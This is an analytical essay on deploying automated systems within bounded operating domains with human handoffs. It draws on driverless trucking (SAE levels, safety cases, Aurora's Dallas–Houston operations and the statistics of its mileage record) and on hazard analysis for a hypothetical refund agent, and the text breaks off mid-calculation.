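# Bounded operating domains and human handoffs as a way to deploy AI agents

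## Operating domains and the kinds of handoff

In hub-to-hub trucking, a human driver takes a freight trailer from the shipper to a terminal near a highway. A driverless truck hauls it to a second terminal, and another human driver delivers it to the customer. Torc, one company developing such trucks, plans for its system to handle both highways and surface streets between the terminals, while people drive the first and last miles inside cities and towns.

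Companies can deploy AI agents using the same division of labour. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over several steps, such as driving, calling software tools or issuing refunds. The company states the conditions under which the agent may act alone, called its operating domain, and leaves the rest of the job to people, so it doesn't have to wait for an agent that can handle everything. A handoff is any transfer of a decision or of control between the agent and a person, in either direction.

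Bounded domains are appealing because the developer only has to validate the agent on the part of the job it does well. But the handoffs may add risk, because a person who receives control late, or without knowing what has just happened, may do worse than someone who had been in charge all along. The boundary may also be temporary. A company that owns a driverless truck has an obvious reason to run it further, and Torc describes people as driving the two ends only "initially".

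### Stating the conditions

The idea of an operating domain comes from driving, where it is called an "operational design domain", or ODD. SAE International's *J3016* (2018), an engineering society's vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These can include weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic. The British standards body's own vocabulary, BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), adopts the definition almost word for word. In one SAE example, which is close to the middle leg of the trailer's journey, a driverless truck carries parts from a sea port to a distribution center 30 miles away, only in daylight and only on the prescribed roads.

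A proper description of an operating domain includes more than a map. An international standard, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, arranges the conditions in a hierarchy and covers both static and dynamic ones. Roads are static, so a company can keep a truck on approved roads by planning the route, but fog can arrive halfway through the trip. A domain exit is the moment when conditions stop matching the operating domain, whether or not the system detects it.

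For that reason a developer has to show more than good driving in good conditions. The University of York's safety guidance, *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, states that the developer should demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control back to a driver or by stopping somewhere suitable. If the developer cannot demonstrate this, the guidance recommends tighter restrictions, which narrow the domain until the evidence covers it.

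### Who responds when the system cannot continue

SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The levels that matter for handoffs are 2, 3 and 4, which differ mainly in who must respond when the system reaches its limits.

At level 2 the system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver supervises it throughout and corrects its mistakes, whether or not it gives a warning. According to the regulation on driver control assistance in EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, such systems "support – but do not replace" the driver.

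At level 3, the system does all of the driving within its domain, and the driver may disengage. When the system approaches the edge of the domain, or when a component fails, it issues a "request to intervene". It then keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready to take over, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021). In the document's example, a car driving itself through a freeway traffic jam comes upon a crash scene and issues the request, and the person takes the wheel and steers around the wreckage.

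SAE International distinguishes monitoring from being receptive to an alert. In its example, a person who becomes aware of a ringing fire alarm had not necessarily been monitoring it. A level 3 user should respond to a request, or to a failure that anyone would feel, such as a broken steering part that pulls the car to the left, but is not expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

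At level 4, the system must deal with the problem without human help. For example, a driverless taxi whose equipment fails in a city center turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for assistance. A car that can pull over by itself where there is a clear shoulder, but needs its driver where there is none, is still at level 3. A level 4 vehicle may prevent a person on board from taking over if a hurried takeover would raise the risk of a crash.

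Trucking companies are aiming for level 4. Fong (2026), in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*, writes that firms such as Aurora, whose trucks run without drivers, want to avoid settling for level 3, even though it is the easier technical problem. The commercial reason is clear, since a truck that needs a person ready in the cab still needs a driver. Fong also notes that level 4 systems request remote assistance when they need it. This is compatible with the SAE scheme as long as the truck can still reach a safe state when nobody answers.

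All the levels describe the role that the design assigns to each party, not what each party actually does. As ISO and SAE International point out, a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver. A regulator can therefore learn from a level number who is supposed to respond, but not who will respond.

### Minimal risk conditions and safety cases

The safe state that a level 4 system has to reach is called a minimal risk condition. The 2018 edition of J3016 described this loosely, as a condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. The 2021 edition, which ISO and SAE International wrote together, tightened it to "a stable, stopped condition". Ideally a truck would park out of traffic, but the definition also allows a stop in the vehicle's current path of travel, so a truck standing in a live lane can qualify.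 "Minimal" means the least risk available at that moment, which may still be considerable.

Regulators can require more than the SAE levels do. China published a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, it requires even a level 3 system to reach a minimum risk condition by itself if the person fails to take over. This closes the most obvious gap in level 3, since the person asked to intervene may be asleep. The rule applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. Drafters are also still changing the terminology. A May 2026 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table of a draft UN regulation with wording about a "mitigated" risk condition.

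A stated domain and a plan for leaving it describe only what the developer intends. The developer justifies them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated domain. For example, a truck developer might claim that its vehicle will detect fog early enough to stop safely. The argument would connect that claim to the sensors' range and the braking distance of a loaded trailer, and the evidence would come from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

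International regulation of automated driving now centers on the safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, reports that the draft UN rules require manufacturers to describe the operating domain by its geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic, and to argue that no unreasonable risk remains within it. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice on the draft from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, also lists a valid safety case among the requirements. The UN adopted the rules in June. UN News (2026) reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that manufacturers must keep monitoring its performance after deployment.

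However, the draft set no numerical pass mark, which Sidley presents as deliberate flexibility. Much therefore depends on how closely the authorities scrutinize manufacturers. They may audit a manufacturer or demand further tests, but the manufacturer writes the argument. Sidley also thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

A safety case covers one domain, so widening the domain requires new evidence. Tests on dry highways in daylight, for example, are weak evidence about driving in rain at night. Widening the domain is a validated extension if the company gathers the new evidence first, and boundary erosion if it doesn't. Weakening the domain's enforcement or the human role without matching evidence also erodes the boundary. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish extension from erosion, because in both cases the company announces that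 its system now does more.

### Five kinds of handoff

People and automated systems pass control and decisions to each other in at least five ways.

| Kind of handoff | What starts it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled transfer at a fixed place | The trip plan | A driverless truck parks at a terminal, and a human driver takes the trailer onward. |
| Advice on request | The system, which keeps control | A robotaxi stops at a blocked lane, and a distant worker suggests a way around. |
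| Takeover on request | The system, which gives up control | A car reaches a crash scene, and its driver takes the wheel. |
| Intervention without a prompt | A person who notices a problem | A driver sees the car following too closely and brakes. |
| Approval before an action | A fixed rule | An agent prepares a case file and waits for an official to sign it off. |

The trailer's journey uses the easiest of these handoffs. Both vehicles are parked when the trailer changes hands, and everyone knows in advance where and roughly when that will happen. A level 3 car also has a human driving before and after the automated stretch, but when it leaves its domain it hands over at speed, to a person who may have been reading and has only seconds to respond.

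Advice and takeover both begin with a request, but they differ in who has control afterwards. A vehicle that receives advice keeps driving itself, so a slow answer mostly causes a delay, as long as the vehicle can wait somewhere safe. A person who intervenes without a prompt gets the least help, because they have to spot the problem as well as solve it.

For software agents, *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) similarly distinguishes checkpoints from escalation. A checkpoint is a pause at a fixed step, where a person approves, rejects or corrects the agent's output every time, however good it looks. Escalation is a pause that the agent starts, for example because the inputs contradict each other or its confidence in an answer falls below a threshold. Checkpoints suit steps that are known in advance to need review, while escalation lets the agent handle common cases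 alone and saves human attention for unusual ones.

Escalation, like the level 3 car, works only if the system detects that it has reached its limit. When the system misses a domain exit, it sends no request. The arrangement then depends on a person noticing the problem unprompted, even though that person has usually been told that watching for problems is not their job.

### From driving to AI in general

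This sort of boundary suits driving because roads have names and rain can be measured. It is less clear what the equivalent would be for a language model that can discuss contract law in one conversation and write software in the next. Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the operational design domain to AI as a whole in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits.

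In engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and its risk combines how likely the hazard is with how severe the harm would be. Both likelihood and severity depend on how a system is used. An invented fact is harmless in a pub quiz but could kill someone in a dosing instruction. A general model has so many possible uses that nobody can list the hazards, let alone rate them, and Khlaaf concludes that the lack of a stated domain has made the evaluation of such models "intractable". The remedy is to assess one use at a time. Aviation regulators already work this way, certifying particular aircraft designs against particular requirements rather than certifying aircraft in general.

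Khlaaf also objects to treating a system as safe because it does what its makers intended. In safety engineering, harm can follow from the intended function as well as from a malfunction. For example, a self-driving car has a system requirement to move into the correct lane before a turn, and a separate safety requirement not to force other drivers to brake or swerve sharply when it does.

There is a strong case for assessing each use separately when a company decides what its system will do and can hold it to that. The case is weaker when anyone can use a model for anything, because people intent on misuse will ignore the domain the developer has specified. Some weaknesses, such as a tendency to obey instructions hidden in a document, also persist across uses, so it makes sense to test for them once, before any deployment. These points don't justify a single safety rating for a general model,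 but general testing can be useful alongside the assessment of each use.

### The categories applied to a refund agent

Khlaaf divides the operating domain of an AI system into five categories. We can illustrate them with an imaginary online shop whose agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays refunds.

The first category is the application. Khlaaf offers 17 broad areas, from arts and culture to security and defence, and advises developers to define the area to fit the actual deployment. "Commerce" would be too vague for the shop. A usable entry might be "refunds of up to $100, on goods the shop itself sold, within 30 days of delivery, for requests in English". A customer who reports an injury from a faulty kettle is outside this domain, so the case goes to a member of staff.

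The next category covers the people involved, whom Khlaaf groups as users and agents. They include the customer, the shop, the owner of the underlying model, anyone whose data appears in the order records, and the "human in the loop", whose presence is supposed to make the system safe. Khlaaf complains that developers often leave this last person's purpose unclear, and borrows a list of nine possible roles from the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. The roles include correcting errors, taking responsibility, slowing the process down, and merely being what the list calls a "warm body". If the shop's supervisor signs off every refund above $100, the shop should decide which role the supervisor has. A supervisor can take the blame for a bad refund without the order history or the time to read it, but needs both to catch more than a few errors.

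Khlaaf's vector category covers the routes by which a hazard enters or spreads: data, the model, software, interfaces, and the way the system is deployed and maintained. For the refund agent, the exposed points are the customer's message, any attached photographs and the connection to the payment system. The next category is protected characteristics, including age, disability, language and race. The shop would have to check whether the agent rejects valid claims more often when customers write in a second language. The last category is assets, or whatever the organisation could lose, which here is mainly money and customer data.

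An assessor then works through combinations of the categories and writes down each hazard. For the shop, one hazard could be that the agent sends a refund to the wrong account, triggered by a message containing text disguised as shop policy that names a new account. The application is refunds, the user is a customer, the vector is input data, no protected characteristic is involved, and the asset is money. Khlaaf's template pairs a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) with a frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The shop might rate this hazard 3B, for a moderate loss that will probably happen. If it changes the payment tool so that refunds can go only to the card used for the order, it rates the hazard again, perhaps as 3E, and repeats the process until no unacceptable risk remains.

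The letters are the least certain part of this method. Khlaaf acknowledges that engineers cannot yet estimate failure probabilities for machine learning systems as they do for hardware, whose parts wear out at measurable rates, and leaves the problem to future work. The method is better for identifying hazards than for showing that they are rare.

Every item in a truck's domain is a condition that someone can check, and the truck can stop when the condition fails. Several of Khlaaf's categories are not like that. Assets and protected characteristics describe what could be lost and who could be hurt. The refund agent cannot leave its domain because a customer is elderly, and a rule that sent every elderly customer to a different queue could itself be discriminatory. The full taxonomy is a checklist for finding hazards, and only part of it, mainly the application, gives a boundary that a machine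 can enforce. Even parts of that boundary are unclear. The $100 limit is exact, but the agent has to use its own interpretation to decide whether a message reports an injury.

When a limit is precise, the shop doesn't have to rely on the agent to respect it. In a method Safin and Balta call tool fencing, the payment tool itself rejects any refund above $100. In another, write staging, the agent creates a pending refund that becomes final only at a later, separate step. These controls matter most for actions that are hard to undo. Safin and Balta rank what an agent can affect on five levels, and payments are in the highest. Their general rule is that an agent should be able to do less when people are less often there to correct it.

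One of Safin and Balta's worked examples shows how such a boundary moves. A public body had an agent that classified incoming documents and emailed them to the responsible department. The designers considered having an expert approve each item before it went out. As the classifier became more accurate, they left that checkpoint out of the production system and sent only low-confidence items to an expert. Safin and Balta justify the change by the drop in misdirected documents, which is the right sort of reason. A misdirected email also still reaches a human who can send it back. But they report neither the error rate nor the confidence threshold, so it is hard to tell whether the change was a validated extension or the beginning of erosion.

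## How Aurora runs driverless trucks between terminals

Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in 2025. It fits heavy trucks from established manufacturers with the Aurora Driver, its set of sensors, computers and software. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* explains how a run works and how the company keeps the truck within its operating domain. Aurora published the report shortly before launch, so it describes a design rather than any particular trip.

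### One run from Dallas to Houston

The run begins at Aurora's terminal in south Dallas. Aurora puts its terminals outside dense urban areas, where it can gather loads from several customers and keep the distance on ordinary streets short. Because it controls the site, it can inspect and service each truck before departure. Only authorised staff can open the software that launches a trip. A fault management system checks the truck's components and can prevent the self-driving mode from switching on if something is wrong. Steady white lights on the outside of the truck show people in the yard that the mode is on.

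The truck then drives itself along ordinary streets to the highway. At the other end, in Houston, it covers 7 miles of such roads to and from the highway, according to Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). These roads are awkward to drive because they have intersections, traffic lights and the occasional pedestrian. Aurora's engineers have written certain traffic rules, such as stopping at a red light, into the software as fixed limits. Within those limits, the system has learned from expert human drivers.

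On the highway the truck cruises at 65 mph, and may go up to 75 mph to merge or overtake. It carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The long-range lidar can detect objects more than 450 metres away, or about 15 seconds ahead at cruising speed. The truck also locates itself on a detailed map. When it finds something the map lacks, such as a closed lane, Aurora can correct the map for all its other trucks.

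The truck leaves the highway, drives to the terminal in north Houston and parks. Aurora's staff carry out a second inspection, and a human driver takes the trailer on to the customer. The other handoffs happen when something goes wrong during the trip.

### The launch domain

Aurora set out the conditions in which it expected the truck to drive itself at launch and during the rest of 2025.

| Condition | Aurora's limit |
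|---|---|
| Place | Public roads in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, starting with the Dallas–Houston route |
| Speed limit of the road | 25 to 75 mph |
| Traffic | Suburban and urban areas, including dense traffic |
| Time | Day and night |
| Road works | Highway work zones with cones and barriers |
| Wind | Up to 25 mph sustained, with gusts up to 35 mph |
| Rain | Light to medium |
| Ice | No deployment on icy roads |

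The rain entry may not have fully applied to the first driverless run, because Aurora planned to add driverless operation in "inclement weather" later in 2025. Anyone with an instrument can check the wind limit, but "light to medium" rain is open to interpretation. Aurora's general rule for weather is even less precise. It covers "conditions for which we understand how the Aurora Driver will perform", so the limit depends on what the company believes it understands.

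Aurora draws the boundary by starting with the roads it wants to serve. Trained drivers first drive these roads by hand to collect data, while engineers simulate the scenarios they expect there. The engineers then list the hazards, turn them into safety requirements and test the truck against each one. If the truck fails a requirement, Aurora's Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders, discusses the risk. The company may then remove, reduce or accept it.

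The same board decides when to launch. Aurora has to complete the safety case for a domain before it runs driverless trucks there, so any later expansion of the domain has to be validated first. But the company's leaders judge whether the evidence is good enough, and the release process also takes business risk into account. TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audited Aurora's safety management system in 2024 at Aurora's request and concluded that it went beyond industry guidance. The audit is useful evidence of how the company deals with safety concerns, but not an independent judgment of whether the truck can drive from Dallas to Houston.

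Aurora can also withdraw trucks after launch. Any employee who thinks there is an unreasonable risk can report it as a possible reason to ground the fleet.

### Keeping the truck inside its domain

The simplest protection is to never send the truck outside its operating domain. Aurora's software prohibits self-driving there and restricts routes by road type, road speed and traffic-control devices. These restrictions work for fixed features of a route. Ice comes and goes, so Aurora decides before departure whether to send its trucks, and keeps them off the road when the route is icy.

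Conditions can still change during a trip, and Aurora may not have written a restriction for every condition. The truck therefore runs automatic checks, called triggers, for signs that it has left its domain or is about to. A trigger may call in a remote assistance specialist, and it often also makes the truck move to a minimal risk condition.

In a storm, spray and dirt can build up on a sensor, and the system detects the loss of range or signal. Nozzles then clean the lens in a fraction of a second with compressed air and washer fluid. If visibility is still poor, the truck slows down. If the storm is too severe for its operating domain, the truck looks for a safe place to pull over and waits for the weather to pass, and a specialist reviews the situation.

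Gusts are harder to handle this way, because a truck that meets a 40 mph gust has already left its domain by the time an onboard check detects it. To stay within a gust limit, a company needs forecasts and some margin for error as well as triggers.

A truck that stops on the shoulder is out of the traffic lanes, but it is still a large stationary object a few feet from vehicles travelling at highway speed. Aurora has therefore marked "preferred pullover" places on frontage roads just off the highway, and the truck drives to one of these if it can. This goes beyond what a minimal risk condition requires. However, the faults that most need a quick stop are also the ones that may leave the truck unable to reach the next exit.

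If a tyre bursts, for example, the truck has to detect the damage, check whether the rest of the system is healthy, and work out if, when and how it can safely pull over. Aurora duplicates the steering, braking, power, communication and computing systems so that a single failure should not stop the truck from doing this.

If the fault clears while the truck is still heading to a place to pull over, the truck resumes its route without human approval. Once it has stopped, it needs a remote specialist's approval, not just advice, before it can return to the route. The first rule leaves more to the machine, and an intermittent fault could clear just long enough for the truck to pass its exit.

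### Remote staff who advise but cannot drive

Aurora's remote assistance specialists work in what the company calls a Command Center, which has staff on duty whenever its driverless trucks are on the road. They can see a truck's sensor feeds and suggest how to deal with something unusual, such as a road closure. They can also speak to police officers on the truck's behalf. They have no controls for steering, braking or accelerating. The truck follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so.

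In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked Aurora for details of this arrangement. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied for the company that it had never designed its system to use specialists as substitute drivers. Under Aurora's safety requirements, a truck's safety should not be affected if a specialist fails to answer the truck's request "for whatever reason". The truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

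At 65 mph a truck travels about 29 metres every second, so a remote driver with a one-second delay would be steering from an image that is 29 metres behind the truck's actual position. If the connection failed, nobody would be steering, whereas a truck that only receives advice would still be driven by its own software. Allowing only advice also helps with security. As Interiano points out, an intruder cannot take over the steering remotely if the truck has no remote steering, and the truck should reject any recommendation that is unsafe to follow.

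However, a truck that can manage when a specialist doesn't respond may still have trouble with bad advice. It can check whether a suggested path is free of obstacles, but if it asked for help because it could not interpret the scene, it may also be unable to tell that the specialist has misread it. For example, the specialist might suggest a lane that is empty because the police have closed it.

Markey also asked how often trucks request help and how long a person takes to respond, on average and at worst. Interiano gave none of these figures, writing that the frequency "varies" and that Aurora could brief the senator privately on sensitive operational details. Markey also asked Aurora to report every crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Interiano repeated that specialists only advise and did not say whether any such event had occurred.

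The missing figures matter even if the truck is as independent as Aurora intends. A truck that needs help on every trip does much less of the job itself than one that needs help once a month, and a large fleet of such trucks would require many more people. An unanswered request may also leave a truck stopped at the side of the road, which is safer than driving blindly but still carries some risk.

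Interiano gave more detail about the staff, who are Aurora employees in Coppell, Texas, and in Pittsburgh. They need a clean record and an ordinary driver's licence, not a commercial truck licence, although some used to supervise Aurora's trucks from the cab. They work 12-hour day or night shifts, with three or four days off between blocks of shifts. Aurora gives them fatigue training and restricts phones and unrelated conversation in the workspace. Twelve hours is still a long time to stay ready for a request that could come at any moment, which is another reason safety shouldn't depend on a quick reply.

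### Scenarios that nobody has thought of

Triggers and pullover places help only if the truck, or someone at Aurora, recognises a problem. To find problems in advance, Aurora sorts driving scenarios by whether its developers know about them and whether the truck can handle them safely. It takes this approach from ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise even though nothing has broken.

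| | The truck handles it safely | The truck does not handle it safely |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers know about it** | A broken-down vehicle on the shoulder, which the trucks pass every day | Icy roads, which Aurora avoids by not deploying |
| **Developers do not know about it** | A helicopter landing on the highway, which Aurora expects the truck to track and avoid like any other object | An oversized load, such as a wind turbine blade, if no developer had ever considered one |

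The aim is to discover unknown unsafe scenarios and make them safe. Engineers who find one can change the software so that the truck can handle it, or change the operating domain so that the truck never encounters it. For example, Aurora has not developed software that can drive on ice, but it can keep the truck at the terminal when roads are icy.

The examples of unknown scenarios are necessarily odd, because a scenario stops being unknown once someone writes it down. Aurora acknowledges this, and adds that its trucks have met oversized loads and can respond to them. Aurora classes the helicopter scenario as safe because it predicts that the truck's general ability to detect objects should cover it. If that prediction is wrong, the scenario belongs in the unsafe column.

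These unknown unsafe scenarios limit what any written domain can do, because it can list conditions such as roads, speeds and weather but not everything that might happen while those conditions hold. A turbine blade can come past on an approved highway on a dry, calm afternoon, and neither the route check nor the weather check would stop the truck. A trigger might still catch the problem if the blade measurably disrupts the sensors. But if the software confidently mistakes the far end of the blade for empty road, no trigger fires and nobody gets a request for help.

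A strong argument for starting with one highway is that a narrower domain produces fewer surprises, though it can't eliminate them. Aurora describes unknown unsafe scenarios as the core challenge and as part of the risk that remains after its safety work.

Aurora looks for unknown dangers through brainstorming, road tests, track tests and simulation. It replays common events from the road and creates many variations on rarer ones. For events its trucks have never encountered, it builds simulations from NHTSA's catalogue of police-reported collision types. On test tracks, it collects data on dangers that are too rare or too risky to study in traffic, such as a person lying across a lane. This work should reduce the number of unknown dangers. It doesn't show how many remain, although the rate at which testing still finds new kinds of failure would be a useful clue.

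### Replaying 29 fatal crashes

Aurora also tested its system by using available data to simulate fatal collisions that involved human-driven heavy trucks on the Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 of them, the Aurora Driver could have been driving the vehicle that initiated the collision. Aurora concludes that its system would have prevented all 29.

This evidence is relevant because the crashes were fatal and happened on the road in the launch domain. If the reconstructions are accurate, the software avoids mistakes that human drivers made there. This is plausible, since a computer doesn't get drowsy or look down at a phone.

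But the test includes only fatal crashes, so it leaves out the many times between 2018 and 2022 when human drivers on the same road avoided a crash. A driverless truck might have handled some of those situations badly. A perfect score on the test would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the truck makes fewer mistakes than human drivers overall.

The sample also cannot contain the kinds of crash that only a driverless truck would cause. A human driver, for example, would probably not mistake a turbine blade for empty road. The 29 cases exclude fatal collisions that another vehicle initiated, which would test whether the truck could escape someone else's mistake.

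Even for the type of crash it does cover, the sample is small. If the truck had a one-in-ten chance of failing in each case, it would still pass all 29 about 5% of the time. The simulation also relies on crash records, which may not capture the exact speed, position and timing of every vehicle, so someone has to fill in the missing details.

### What the mileage record shows

The other source of evidence is the trucks' driving record. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reported that they had passed 100,000 driverless miles in early October 2025, and its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reported a total of more than 250,000 as of January 2026. The total passed 370,000 in April. Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026) put it at 440,000 by June. In its second-quarter results, Aurora (2026) reported no collisions attributed to the Aurora Driver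 over "hundreds of thousands" of driverless miles.

The word "attributed" matters because the company claims only that the Aurora Driver was not to blame for any collisions, not that the trucks had none. "Driverless" also needs qualifying, because an observer rode in the cab for part of this period at a partner's request.

Taken at face value, the record is good. It also contains almost no information about fatal crashes, because these are so rare per mile. US federal statistics for the early 2020s put the rate at roughly 1.7 large trucks in fatal crashes for every 100 million miles that large trucks travel. At that rate, the number of fatal crashes to expect in 440,000 miles is:

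440,000 × 1.7 ÷ 100,000,000 ≈ 0.0075

If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of having none is *e* raised to minus the expected number, which here is about 99.3%. Trucks with human drivers would therefore almost certainly have covered the same distance without a fatal crash.

The same formula shows which crash rates the record can rule out. By the usual statistical standard, a rate is ruled out if it would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time, which happens when the expected number of crashes is above about 3. Three crashes in 440,000 miles is about 680 per 100 million miles, or 400 times the rate for ordinary trucks. The mileage alone cannot rule out any rate below that. Nobody has reason to think that Aurora's trucks are that dangerous, but the evidence that they are safer comes from testing and engineering rather than from the crash record.

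Aurora expects to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. It reported that the trucks it runs for one customer, Werner, were each on course to drive 225,000 miles a year. At that rate, 200 trucks would drive 45 million miles a year.

| Driverless miles | Fatal crashes expected at the ordinary truck rate | Chance that an ordinary fleet would have none |
|---|---|---|
| 440,000 | 0.0075 | 99.3% |
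| 10 million | 0.17 | 84% |
| 45 million (200 trucks for a year) | 0.77 | 47% |
| 176 million (200 trucks for almost four years) | 3.0 | 5% |

So by this standard, a fleet of 200 trucks would have to run for almost four years without a fatal crash to show that it was safer than ordinary trucks. Even a safer fleet could easily fail this test. If Aurora's trucks had fatal crashes at half the ordinary rate, they would have only a 22% chance of covering 176 million miles without one. If they had one or two fatal crashes, Aurora would need even more miles to meet the standard.

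The ordinary rate is also an easy benchmark to beat, because it covers trucks on all roads and in all weather, while Aurora's trucks spend most of their time on highways and stay off icy roads. Human drivers would probably have a lower rate under the same restrictions, in which case a fair comparison would take more miles. The benchmark also counts every truck in a fatal crash, whoever was to blame, so comparing it with "attributed" collisions would be biased in Aurora's favor. Aurora also keeps changing the truck, and miles from older software on one route are weaker evidence about new software on another.

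Less serious collisions are more common, so they become informative sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that human truck drivers cause one reportable collision every million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have a 64% chance of driving 440,000 miles without causing one, but only about a 1% chance of driving 4.4 million. With 200 trucks, Aurora could cover 4.4 million miles within months. However, minor collisions are an imperfect guide to fatal ones, because a truck could reliably avoid bumps in slow traffic and still fail in a rare emergency at 65 mph. For now, confidence in the truck's safety has to rest mostly on the safety case.

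### The driver's other jobs

When a tyre bursts, a human truck driver gets out, looks at the damage, warns other traffic and calls for help. The Aurora Driver can pull over and alert the Command Center, but someone still has to come out and replace the tyre. Preferred pullover places make the repair easier because the crew can work on a frontage road instead of beside a freeway.

Warning other traffic turned out to be a legal problem as well as a practical one, because a truck with nobody on board cannot set out the warning devices that US rules require. When a truck stops on a road or its shoulder, the driver has ten minutes to put these devices, usually three reflective triangles, at specified places in front of the truck and behind it.

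In 2023 Aurora and the robotaxi company Waymo asked to use flashing amber lights on the cab instead. FMCSA (2024), the federal trucking regulator, denied the request for lack of supporting data, according to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*. Aurora later obtained a temporary waiver to use the lights while reporting on their performance.

FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for Exemption* (2026), a notice about Aurora's second request, reports that 34 trucks covered more than 500,000 miles under the waiver between October 2025 and January 2026. Nobody crashed into a stopped truck, and Aurora knew of no faults in the lights. The mileage was about twice Aurora's driverless total at the time, so people must have been in the cab for much of it. More importantly, the lights matter only when a truck has stopped,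 and in three months they were on for a total of nearly 10 hours. Ten hours without a crash is very little evidence about whether the lights protect a stopped truck as well as triangles do.

Aurora's practical arguments are stronger. Wind can knock triangles over or blow them away, and a driver who sets them out has to walk beside moving traffic. But triangles can warn people before they reach the truck. The existing rules give special instructions for trucks that stop near a curve or the crest of a hill, where approaching drivers may not see a light fixed to the cab until they are very close. Preferred pullover places would also help by keeping more stopped trucks off the highway.

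*FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that the agency granted a five-year exemption for the lights in October, and that OOIDA, an association of truckers who own their vehicles, questions whether the lights are safe. By law, the agency can grant an exemption only if it expects safety to be at least as good as under the normal rule. The waiver was a sensible way to collect evidence before a wider change, but the evidence was thin for a fleet that Aurora projected could grow to thousands of trucks within five years.

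Drivers also deal with officials at the roadside. After a collision, the truck is designed to stop, alert a specialist and lock itself in place. Amber lights above the side mirrors then flash alternately to signal that emergency workers can approach. They can call a phone number and find the truck's documents in a lockbox. Emergency workers need to recognise the signal, so Aurora publishes a guide and meets regularly with public safety officials.

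Inspections are less settled. Aurora can inspect a truck at its own terminals, but officers may want to weigh or examine it on the way, at a weigh station designed for a driver who pulls in and answers questions. In May 2026 Aurora reported that it had recently begun testing stops at weigh stations and refuelling at truck stops, with people supervising. On the short run between Dallas and Houston, its own staff can do much of this work at either end, but the further a truck travels from a terminal, the more of the driver's other jobs Aurora has to automate or find someone else to do.

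## Why truck developers are moving beyond the hubs

Aurora always planned to go beyond its terminals. Chris Urmson, its co-founder and chief executive, told an industry panel in January 2026 that "going to customer sites is clearly the right answer". According to Transport Topics' *Autonomous Truck Developers Set Stage for Large-Scale Deployment*, most of the leading developers now aim for direct-to-customer freight, in which the driverless truck goes all the way from the shipper's site to the receiver's.

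### The original case for hubs

Hub-to-hub freight lets a developer put off automating the parts of a delivery with the most junctions, pedestrians and cramped loading yards. Most of the miles on a long trip are on the highway, so a truck that drives itself only between hubs still does most of the driving. The safety case is also simpler, because it covers only a few roads. Uber promoted the idea in 2018 as "transfer hubs" and argued that cheaper long-distance freight would create more work for local drivers.

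Lior Ron, who was leading Uber's freight business at the time, is now chief operating officer of Waabi, which develops self-driving software for Volvo trucks. He says of hub-to-hub freight, "At best, I would call it crutches for autonomy." Torc plans to start with people driving the two ends of each trip, but its chief commercial officer, Andrew Culhane, also expects autonomous freight to end up looking much like freight today, rather than "some broken process created by way of autonomy".

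### What the extra handoffs cost

The main complaint is the cost of the extra local moves. In FreightWaves' *Beyond the highway*, Ron puts it at "$200 to $300 on both sides", which could mean at each end or for both ends together, and says that customers will not pay any of it.

Either way, the cost matters much more on a short route. *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 中财网, puts Aurora's target price above $2 a mile when Aurora runs and insures the truck. The table uses exactly $2 a mile to price the middle leg and compares the local moves with that price.

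| Middle leg | Price at $2 a mile | Local moves at $400–600 (Ron's figure for each end) | Local moves at $200–300 (Ron's figure for both ends) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 miles | $120 | 333–500% of the price | 167–250% |
| 240 miles (about Dallas–Houston) | $480 | 83–125% | 42–63% |
| 600 miles (Fort Worth–El Paso) | $1,200 | 33–50% | 17–25% |
| 1,000 miles (Fort Worth–Phoenix) | $2,000 | 20–30% | 10–15% |

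On the Dallas–Houston run, the two local moves could cost as much as the highway trip. The figures may be somewhat too high because Ron counts the whole cost of the local moves as additional, even though a truck that goes door to door also has to drive those miles.

For hubs to pay, the middle leg has to save more than the local moves cost. From 2027 Aurora plans to let customers own the trucks and subscribe to the driving system, for a target price of more than $0.85 a mile. Suppose that a human driver costs a carrier $1 a mile. Replacing the driver then saves at most 15 cents a mile, and the distance at which hubs break even is:

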